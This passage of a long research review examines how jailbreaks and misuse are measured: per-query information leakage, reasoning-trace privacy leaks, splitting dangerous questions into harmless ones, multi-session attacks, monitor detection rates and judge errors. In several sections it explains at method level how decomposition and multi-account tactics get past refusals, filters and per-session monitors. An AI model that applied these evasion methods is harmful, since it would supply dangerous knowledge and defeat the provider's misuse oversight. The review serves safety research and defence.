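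This explanation predicts a slope of about −1.2, which the slopes for gpt-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 seem precise enough to exclude. But the critic's estimates may be lower than $h(p)$. If the critic detected 57% of the information at a success rate of 0.1% and all of it at 3%, the slope would be −1. This is plausible because the critic has fewer successes to learn from at low success rates.

The size of the reported leak also raises a question about which replies were used to estimate it. Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that revealing token probabilities or traces adds about 0.5 bits per query and reduces the typical jailbreak to tens of queries. A yes-or-no label can carry 0.5 bits only if between 11% and 89% of the labels are successes. If an attack stops at its first success and takes 30 queries on average, only about 3% of its queries succeed, and the label's entropy is only 0.21 bits. The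 replies used for the estimates must therefore have included a much larger share of successes than the attacks did. If so, $I$ doesn't describe a typical query in the attack, and it is unclear why it should predict the number of queries so well.

They also advise providers to keep the leak below one bit per query so that attackers need many queries. A yes-or-no flag can never carry more than one bit, so this advice rules out almost nothing.

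To rule out the simpler explanation, the paper would have to report the success rate per query in each setting, so readers could compare the results with $h(p)$. It would also have to state which replies went into the estimates and what share of them were successes.

The most useful data would be success rates at the first, second, tenth and later queries for the same request. If attackers learn from the extra signals, attacks with and without them should start out equally successful and then diverge. If the models that give extra signals are just more compliant, the difference should be there from the first query. An even better experiment would choose a T that exists before the attack starts, such as whether the model will answer a certain prompt that the attacker hasn't yet sent, and measure how much the earlier refusals reveal about T.

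### Less random replies

Kaneko and Baldwin also made the models' word choices less random by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, in separate tests, the nucleus sampling threshold from 0.95 to 0.5. In nucleus sampling, the model chooses only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to the threshold. The slope stayed close to −1 at every setting, but attacks needed more queries when the replies were less random.

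Kaneko and Baldwin describe the points on the graph as shifting upwards in parallel as randomness falls. If so, attackers needed more queries for the same $I$, and randomness must affect the number of queries in a way the formula omits. Under the formula, the points could only move up and to the left along the same line. MBZUAI does describe a shift to the left. Kaneko and Baldwin also call the rise in queries exponential, but their formula implies that halving $I$ only doubles the number of queries.

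Temperature can change the number of queries without any learning. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it answers or refuses, and at a temperature of 1 it answers a certain prompt 10% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the model now answers with probability

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.012$$

and an attacker who repeats the prompt needs 82 tries on average rather than 10. For a prompt that works 60% of the time, the same change raises the success rate to 69%. A low temperature therefore makes it harder to succeed by repeating a prompt that rarely works, and slightly easier with one that usually works.

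Other studies have found mixed effects. *Leak@k* (2025) found that models that had unlearned something became more likely to reveal it as more replies were sampled. A model trained with one unlearning method leaked clearly when the temperature and the nucleus threshold were both 1.0, but hardly at all when both were 0.2. The private-data attack in *Spore*, however, worked about equally well against GPT-5.4 at low and high temperatures.

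### What reasoning traces reveal

Several independent studies have found that reasoning traces contain information that the final answers omit. They mostly count how often a model repeats confidential details, and none measures how many queries an attack takes.

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave models invented user profiles and asked them whether to share particular details, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant. They told the models to replace personal details in their reasoning with placeholders. Eight reasoning models still included at least one real detail in 19% to 78% of their traces, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 49%.

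Green and colleagues also lengthened three models' reasoning traces from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The answers became more private, by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private details rose by about 12 points. More reasoning can therefore protect private details from a user who sees only the answer while exposing them to one who sees the trace.

In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to Kaneko and Baldwin's way of producing traces. They put invented personal details into the conversation and then asked six models for them, either directly or with an instruction to think step by step. They tried eleven kinds of detail, 100 times each. On average, the models repeated the detail in 52.3% of replies when asked directly and 86.3% when told to think step by step. The increase was largest for OpenAI's o3, from 16.8% to 63.7%.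 For social security numbers alone, Llama 3.3's rate rose from 4% to 100%.

Ahrend and colleagues counted a leak whether it appeared in the reasoning or in the final answer, so their result doesn't separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of the instruction on the model's behaviour. The drop from a thousand queries to a few dozen may be ambiguous in the same way.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of showing the reasoning trace, using newer models. The system prompts contained invented records about three people and a rule against disclosing anyone else's data to the user. With reasoning off, Qwen3 8B leaked protected data in 55% of replies. Turning reasoning on reduced leaks to 42% of final answers, but also showing the user the trace raised the total to 65% of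 replies. For Apertus 8B, reasoning raised the leak rate in answers from 69% to 79%, and showing the trace brought the total to 87%.

The models differed widely. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked protected data in its answers, but 50% of its replies exposed such data somewhere, compared with 3% of Gemma 4 31B's. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

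Hiding the trace doesn't stop every leak, because answers sometimes reveal what the trace doesn't. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) covers 4,000 replies from four models with reasoning switched on. Sensitive conclusions appeared in both the trace and the answer in 2,855 replies, only in the trace in 440, and only in the answer in 402. A user who saw only the answers would have found a leak in 81% of replies, compared with 92% for a user who saw both.

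A summary of the trace can also leak confidential information. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers to unauthorized users, but the summaries of its reasoning that Google's API returned often contained it.

*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found similar evidence in a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. After the model had unlearned hazardous material, 19.7% of its traces still contained sensitive content. But such measurements are easily distorted. In one run described in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), suppressing the trace raised answer accuracy to its maximum, so a test that removed the trace would have made the model seem to remember more.

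These studies support the idea that traces leak extra bits when T is a text, such as a system prompt or an unlearned page. They provide much less support when T is the set of prompts that get past a model's refusals, because a trace can repeat a patient's diagnosis without revealing anything about those prompts. The gap between 3% and 50% also makes it risky to apply an average from seven older models to a new one.

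### No replication on newer models

*Spore* comes closest to a replication, applying the formula to models from 2026. However, it estimated the number of bits per query from the rate at which failures declined with repeated attempts, rather than estimating the leak separately, so the result can't confirm that a separately measured leak predicts the number of queries.

Their data can be used to check one part of the formula. If each query leaks the same number of bits, each additional attempt should reduce the share of secrets not recovered by the same factor. Against GPT-5.4, the attack failed to recover 30.5% of the secrets at the first attempt. If that share had kept falling by the same factor, 0.3% would have remained after five attempts, but 6.1% did. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 29.6% after one attempt to 19.8% after five, instead of the predicted 0.2%. Some secrets were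 evidently much harder to extract than others, and more attempts of the same kind did little to recover them.

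## Can harmful knowledge leak without a jailbreak?

Harmful knowledge can leak without a jailbreak, at least in tests that use multiple-choice questions. Attackers who asked a model only harmless-looking questions became better at answering dangerous ones, and they often improved more than attackers who tried to jailbreak the model. It is much less clear how much this would help someone do real harm.

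### Two kinds of attacker

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they want. A security adversary, which includes anyone looking for a jailbreak, wants a forbidden output. Each reply scores 1 if it is forbidden and 0 otherwise, and the model is secure only if no prompt can produce a 1.

An inferential adversary wants to become more certain of the answer to a dangerous question, and each reply that helps may be one the provider is happy to give. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a harmless parallel in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, where someone building a robot could ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, then combine the answers.

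The attacker in earlier sections wanted to learn a fact about the model, such as its system prompt or which requests it refuses. An inferential adversary instead wants to learn a fact about the world, which may also be available in a library.

### Scoring a change in belief

Let $p_0$ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before asking the model anything, and $p_1$ the probability after reading all the replies. Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage (IIL) as

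$$\text{IIL} = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If a question has several dangerous answers, the score is the sum over all of them.

The logarithm alone would treat very different attackers alike. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 both multiply the belief by nine, and $\ln 9 \approx 2.197$. But the first attacker now has the answer, and the second still thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Weighting by the final belief separates them:

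$$0.9 \times 2.197 \approx 1.98 \qquad\qquad 0.009 \times 2.197 \approx 0.02$$

Unlike mutual information, IIL also doesn't count growing confidence in wrong answers. Suppose an attacker starts with four equally likely options and becomes certain of a wrong one. The attacker's uncertainty has fallen by 2 bits, but IIL is zero because $p_1$ is zero. Glukhov and colleagues regard this outcome as acceptable for the provider. IIL is also zero for an attacker who learns nothing. It can be negative, but never below $-p_0/e$, which is at least about −0.37, so replies that mislead the attacker on some questions do little to lower an average over many.

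The formula covers all the replies together, so it can register harm that no single reply contains.

### The experiment

In a preprint, Glukhov and colleagues used questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test that stands in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They kept the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that the safety filter Llama Guard 3 classed as unsafe. They attacked Llama-3.1-70B, with Llama Guard screening both queries and replies and a smaller filter checking for jailbreaks.

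The attackers were two smaller language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They split each dangerous question into harmless-looking ones and used the larger model's replies to choose an answer. For comparison, the same two models used PAIR, one of the jailbreak methods in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, to seek a direct answer. A typical attack involved six interactions. The researchers measured the attacking model's belief by the token probabilities it gave the answer options.

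| Attacker and subject | IIL, splitting | IIL, jailbreak | p-value of the difference | Filter warnings per attack, splitting | Filter warnings per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

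An attacker who started at 25% would score 0.95 by reaching about 81%, and 0.16 by reaching about 38%.

Splitting scored higher in all four comparisons and set off fewer warnings. But for Mistral-7B, the difference on chemistry isn't statistically significant, and the difference on biology wouldn't be either under the stricter threshold of 0.0125, which corrects for running four tests. The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is stronger. The questions also put the jailbreak method, PAIR, at a disadvantage, because the filter blocks every one of them when asked directly. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR did worse because it had to get past the filter and still obtain a clear answer to the whole question.

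The version Glukhov and colleagues published in 2025 is larger, with 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, three attacking models and four models under attack. Splitting again gained more on average. Unlearning had cut one target model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 82% to 44%, but they found that splitting remained about as effective against it. A likely reason is that the attacker needs only the component facts, which unlearning may leave in place.

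The two methods overlap, since a jailbreak method can also succeed by inference. On one biology question, splitting raised Mistral-7B's belief in the correct answer from 10% to 98.5%, an IIL of 2.25. PAIR, the jailbreak method, raised it to 80%, an IIL of 1.66, with a rewording so innocent that the filters passed both the prompt and the reply.

Splitting a question into smaller ones often failed when the attacker left out necessary context. It also failed when the answer was a single fact that nobody could work out from other facts, which was more common in chemistry. The danger is therefore greatest when someone can work out the answer by reasoning.

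### Who the attacker is

The score depends on what the attacker already knew. In each row below, the attacker ends up with the same belief.

| Initial belief | Final belief | IIL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 4.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

A provider therefore can't state its model's IIL without specifying the attacker, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in starting beliefs make attackers hard to compare. IIL is also higher when an attacker corrects a confident mistake than when it starts with no opinion. Mistral-7B began the question above with 84% on a wrong answer, so its probability for the correct answer had more room to rise than that of an attacker with no opinion, who would have started at 25%.

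Small models have little knowledge of advanced biology, so they have a lot to learn. An expert would have less to learn but would ask better questions, and the experiments can't show which effect is larger.

### What a multiple-choice question can measure

According to Glukhov and colleagues, experts did not consider the WMDP questions and answers explicitly dangerous. The multiple-choice format also makes the attacker's task much easier than planning real harm, because choosing among four options requires at most 2 bits of information and a real attacker has no list of options.

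A model can also guess some answers from their form. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions after unlearning. An attack raised the model's accuracy on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21 questions, compared with 14% of the other seven. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that some apparent gains in knowledge come from better guessing.

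Trials with people come closer to measuring harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned novices to use either language models or the internet alone while attempting five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. This design measures what people can do rather than what they believe, and it compares the model with a realistic alternative. IIL compares the attacker's beliefs only with their own earlier beliefs, so it counts a fact as leaked even if a search engine would have supplied it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 biology novices but gave them written and programming tasks instead of laboratory work.

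### Questions that models refuse

Commercial models hardly ever refuse WMDP questions, so an attacker has no reason to split one into parts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions.

The researchers therefore built a harder test. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite WMDP questions into 4,800 more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. Only 50 biology questions passed every filter. The researchers then measured "misuse uplift", the share of questions an attacker gets right with the strong model's help minus the share a weak model gets right alone. Unlike IIL, this measure counts only correct answers and ignores confidence.

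The table shows the share of correct answers for each strong model, with at most twelve calls to that model per question. In the last column, the attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model with extra training in splitting harmless questions.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
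| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting had by far the largest advantage against GPT-5, which rarely answered the original questions but answered 48.3% of the smaller ones. Jailbreaks worked better than splitting against the models that answered most questions directly. None of these models is current, but the pattern suggests that splitting becomes more attractive relative to jailbreaks as refusals become harder to bypass.

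Because the researchers chose questions that weak models got wrong, the weak baseline is artificially low. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, and the GPT-5 result is about twice that. A control experiment suggests that the attacker gained real knowledge. On questions that the strong model was willing to answer, splitting a question into smaller ones did worse than asking it directly, so splitting doesn't improve accuracy by itself.

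### Requests spread over several sessions

A provider that checks one conversation at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same parts of two harmful projects in three ways. An attempt succeeded if it obtained at least half the items on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% with everything in one prompt, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% with each part in a separate session. Refusals also accounted for fewer of the failures when the parts were in separate sessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful increase in success rate.

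Liao and colleagues ask whether better models make this worse. Let $R$ be the probability that a model's answers to $k$ allowed questions combine into something forbidden, and $R^*$ the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the distribution of its training data perfectly. They prove that

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the model's average shortfall from the ideal on question $i$, in nats. As a model improves, the shortfall shrinks and $R$ must approach $R^*$. If the training data contain the pieces of a dangerous answer, a very good model will therefore supply them.

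The theorem is of little use for real models. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once its right-hand side reaches 1. With five questions, this happens when the shortfall on each answer is 0.4 nats, which in a 300-token answer is an average of about 0.0013 nats per token.

Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful aims into five questions each, and a panel of language models judged which model's combined answers would help an attacker more. Larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families tended to beat smaller ones. GPT-5.2 fully refused 1.8% of the smaller questions and partially refused 19.2%, yet its answers remained competitive, so a partial refusal can evidently leave enough for an attacker to use. The panel only compared answers with each other, and no human experts checked its verdicts.

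### Detecting the pattern

Filters that judge one prompt at a time detect split questions poorly. When Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, its AUC was 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for split questions. Training it on examples of both raised these to 0.89 and 0.76. They also kept each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. With a larger model as the judge, this raised the AUC for split questions from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by adding harmless queries.

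Isak and Dressman's detector keeps a running list of the components each user has obtained and compares it with experts' lists of what an attack requires. It caught 75% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that checked each session separately. Their detector can catch only attacks that experts have described in advance, and a user with several accounts could evade it.

Some attackers use several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic in which attackers had Claude Code work against thirty targets in small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. The paper's own monitor groups similar requests from all users and examines suspicious groups. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while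 interrupting 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 of 27,200. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms.

Liao and colleagues search past queries for ones that seem to serve the same hidden aim. A model judging the queries caught 52.1% of harmful aims when it saw one query and 74.1% when it saw five related ones. But the search often picked the wrong query when the researchers added similar ones with other aims. A provider would also have to store and search its users' histories, which raises privacy problems.

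Even a monitor that detects misuse accurately may give its warning at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on models that use software tools. Monitors that evaluated the model's actions had AUCs of up to about 0.95 for split tasks, but their first warning fell between the first harmful step and the completion of the attack in only 33–50% of harmful cases. Nearly all the mistimed warnings came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. When each part is harmless on its own, it is hard to say which one should count as the first harmful step.

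### How the two views differ

| | Kaneko and Baldwin's jailbreaker | Inferential adversary |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Which prompts the model will answer | The answer to a dangerous question |
| What counts as success | A forbidden reply | More belief in the correct answer after all the replies |
| How to measure progress | Bits about the model's refusals | IIL |
| What changing the model does | Makes earlier evidence out of date | Leaves the attacker's knowledge intact |
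| What a defence must do | Block forbidden replies and reveal less about which prompts work | Limit what acceptable replies add up to |

Either measure can be zero when the other is not. If the model was certain to answer a set of questions, its replies give no information about its refusals, but they may still raise the attacker's belief in a dangerous answer from 0.1 to 0.9. A successful jailbreak has an IIL of zero if the forbidden reply only repeats what the attacker already knew.

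An attack can also target a fact about the model without a jailbreak. Fairoze and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker must infer a yes-or-no fact about confidential text given to the model, using only the model's ordinary replies. The attacker prepares by studying how the same public model writes when the fact is true and when it is false. Every reply is harmless, as with an inferential adversary, but the operator can remove or change the confidential text.

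A filter that caught every forbidden reply would stop a security adversary but not an inferential adversary, who never needs such a reply. Glukhov and colleagues therefore propose "information censorship", which caps expected IIL but also makes the model less useful to honest users.

A limit on queries also does less to protect dangerous facts than to protect information about a model's refusals. An attacker can learn about those refusals only by querying that model, so its provider can control how fast anyone learns about them. Other models may know the same dangerous fact, so an attacker who reaches one provider's limit can put the remaining questions to another provider's model.

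## How should jailbreak success be measured?

Most evaluations report a single attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack got a reply that a judge counted as a success. That rate means little unless readers also know how many tries the attacker had, what the attacker could see, and how often the judge was wrong. Even then, it doesn't show whether the replies were useful.

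### The number of tries

The attack success rate usually counts requests rather than attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A request counts as a success if any one of the replies to it is successful, so an evaluator can raise the rate just by allowing more tries.

In a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, one had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 replies per request to choose from and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

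Repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 unaltered requests from an earlier benchmark and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. The best of the benchmark's 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge. The benchmark's own baseline was a single reply to each unaltered request.

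The effect also appears at an ordinary temperature. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 7B on 50 unaltered requests from AdvBench at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. None of the requests succeeded with one reply each, but with 100 replies each, half succeeded according to the strictest of three judges, and about 42% according to an informal reading by hand.

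The number of tries can reverse a ranking of attacks. On another small open model, Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in fiction. Rewriting led 64% to 32% when it had up to 25 replies per request and the fiction attack had one. When both had up to five, the fiction attack led 66% to 16%. The second comparison also allowed rewriting only one search instead of five separate ones, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

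### Differences between requests

If request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ on each independent try, the expected success rate over $n$ requests after $K$ tries is

$$\text{ASR}(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^K\right]$$

The success rate after repeated tries depends on every $p_i$, not just their average. Suppose half the requests succeed 10% of the time on each try and the other half never succeed. The average chance per try is 5%, but the success rate can't exceed 50%, however many tries are made. If every request had a 5% chance, the success rate would approach 100%.

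| Tries per request | Half at 10%, half at 0% | All at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 100% |

An evaluator who measured only the first row couldn't tell the two sets apart. Predicting from the average always overstates later success if the requests differ at all.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied Llama 2's temperature, which controls how random its replies are. The success rate with a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the success rate with 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough for at least one of 49 tries to succeed.

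Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, describes these differences with a trap model, a kind of model that physicists use for particles escaping from traps of varying depth. Each request has a barrier $E$, and a randomly altered version of it succeeds with probability $e^{-E}$. The barriers follow a bell curve across requests. The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ altered versions, with one reply to each, is then approximately the average

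$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-N e^{-E}}\right]$$

The full model has five fitted parameters and also accounts for temperature and repeated replies to the same version, but this average depends only on the mean and spread of $E$.

Earlier studies fitted a power law, under which each doubling of the number of tries breaks the same proportion of the still unbroken requests. Biroli found that this proportion grows with the number of tries. On Qwen2.5-7B, his measurements imply that a doubling broke about 20% of the unbroken requests at around 30 tries and about 46% at around 3,000. When he fitted the power law and the trap model to data from up to 100 tries and extrapolated to 10,000, the trap model's estimate of the unbroken share was off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, and the power law's by about 2.

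The safety ranking of two models can reverse between one try and a hundred, because the spread of barriers can matter more than their average height. Biroli's fitted numbers imply that a single try succeeds about 20% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 6% on Gemma 2 9B, which makes Gemma look safer. After 100 tries, however, about 14% of requests would remain unbroken on Llama and only 4% on Gemma, because Llama's barriers vary more and the highest ones are very hard to pass. These figures don't establish which model is safer in practice, since Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack for each model separately.

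The size of the benchmark limits how many tries any such curve can usefully cover. Once attacks have succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve describes only that request. With 400 requests, Biroli reached this point after roughly 100 tries on the smaller of his two main models.

### How judges go wrong

Early studies counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In 2024, the StrongREJECT benchmark introduced a score that is zero for a refusal and otherwise depends on how specific and convincing the reply is. Nguyen and colleagues compared both approaches with a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences. They used the model Qwen3-30B to apply the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives average success rates across three small open models.

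| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to translated requests and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor answering it. Kaneko and Baldwin relied on Moderation API flags, which can also count replies that don't answer the request as successes. The fiction row shows that no judge is always the strictest. The judges also handled multiple replies to one request differently, so the table compares whole procedures rather than verdicts on single replies.

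A judge can flag failed jailbreaks as successes or miss successful ones. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are successes, and recall is the share of successes that the judge flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.97. Three general chat models had precisions from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so one of them missed 94% of the successes.

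If an attack truly succeeds with probability $\alpha$ on a single try, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{recall} \times \alpha + \text{false alarm rate} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

where the false alarm rate is the share of failures that the judge wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, both of which the attack truly breaks half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a recall of 76% and a false alarm rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. Using the same judge for both models therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

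More tries make false alarms much more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random, and a model gives 100 harmless replies to a request, the chance of at least one false "success" is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

In the earlier example, where half the requests never succeed, the measured success rate after 100 tries would be about 82% instead of 50%. If the judge always made its mistakes on the same few requests, the measured rate would be much closer to 50%, so evaluators need to know which requests the judge gets wrong as well as how often it errs.

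Biroli had two judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, score the same 4 million replies from a small Qwen model. Granite flagged 4.4% as harmful and HarmBench 0.3%. He then labelled a sample of 500 by hand without seeing the verdicts. Only 14% of Granite's flags were right, compared with 79% of HarmBench's. But of the harmful replies that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench 30%.

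Of 96 labelled replies that neither judge had flagged, three were harmful. If that share holds for all the replies they didn't flag, the judges missed about 120,000 harmful replies and caught about 29,000. The true rate would then be about 3.7%, close to Granite's 4.4%, even though six in seven of Granite's flags were wrong. An estimate based on three harmful replies is very uncertain, but a judge's overall rate can be plausible even when most of its flags are wrong.

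Granite did worst on the 20 hardest requests. It was right in only 2 of the 97 cases where it alone flagged a reply to one of these. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies to these requests, enough to make about three quarters of such requests appear to succeed after 100 tries even if none did. At high numbers of tries, the success curve may therefore reflect the judge's errors rather than the model's behavior.

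### Judging only the relevant part

Some jailbreaks lead the model to surround its answer with code, stories or other padding, which can confuse a judge. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to remove this padding before judging, using a language model for each step. The system splits the reply into chunks of meaning and selects those that bear on the original request. It then scores and comments on the selection's relevance and conciseness, uses the comments to improve the selection, and repeats this until the score stops rising. Finally, it judges only the remaining chunks, and counts the reply as a success only if they answer the request completely.

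JailMeter adapts the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what matters for a task. The original method balances two amounts of mutual information, but JailMeter uses scores from a language model instead of calculating these amounts.

To test JailMeter, Huang, Zhang and colleagues collected 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, leaving out obvious refusals. People labelled 73 of the replies as successful jailbreaks. JailMeter agreed with the labels in 97.3% of cases. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed in 77.9%, so accuracy alone makes poor judges look good. Without the selection step, the same final judge agreed in 87.9% of cases. Selecting the relevant chunks once raised this to 90.9%, and repeated improvement raised it to 97.3%.

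JailMeter's accuracy depends heavily on the model that runs it. It was 97.3% with GPT-4o mini but 91.2% with the larger GPT-4o. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran JailMeter and four other judges on the same Qwen model and compared them with HarmBench's classifier. On JailMeter's own 330 replies, JADES was the most accurate at 95.2%. It splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT came second at 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier came third. All three were more accurate than JailMeter. Huang, Zhang and colleagues had measured StrongREJECT's accuracy at only 80.9% on the same replies.

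Even these judges aren't accurate enough for attacks that make many attempts. JailMeter's best result includes five false alarms among 257 failures, or 1.9%. At that rate, if errors were independent, 100 failed replies would produce at least one false success 86% of the time. The true figure would be lower for a model that mostly gives plain refusals, which are easier to judge. Still, an evaluator who counts the best of 100 replies should have a person check the reply on which each success is based.

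Even a perfect judge couldn't correct for badly chosen requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a benchmark had listed as violating OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might in seven, and clearly wouldn't in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

### Whether the answers are any use

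A jailbreak can make a model answer and also make it answer badly. Measuring this on dangerous requests is difficult, because few people can tell a good answer from a bad one and there is usually no unrestricted model to compare with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions whose answers are known, such as school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

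$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The second accuracy covers only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. After the PAIR attack, which had a tax of 91%, it solved only about 8% of the problems it answered. Countermanding the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so PAIR itself caused the loss. Filling the prompt with examples of answered questions reduced accuracy very little, though on biology questions this method got an answer less than 20% of the time. An attack's success rate had no clear relation to its tax.

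Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's real safety training by rewording math problems to mention bombs or drugs. The model refused 92.8% of these problems. Two of the attacks made it answer more than 99% of them, but the attacks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. The researchers used problems reworded to mention unicorns and potions as the comparison, to check that the strange wording wasn't causing the drop.

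The tax didn't shrink with larger models or grow with harder problems. But all the models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle convoluted prompts better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues object that mathematics and biology questions may not represent real malicious requests, which often ask for a plan or a piece of writing rather than a single correct answer.

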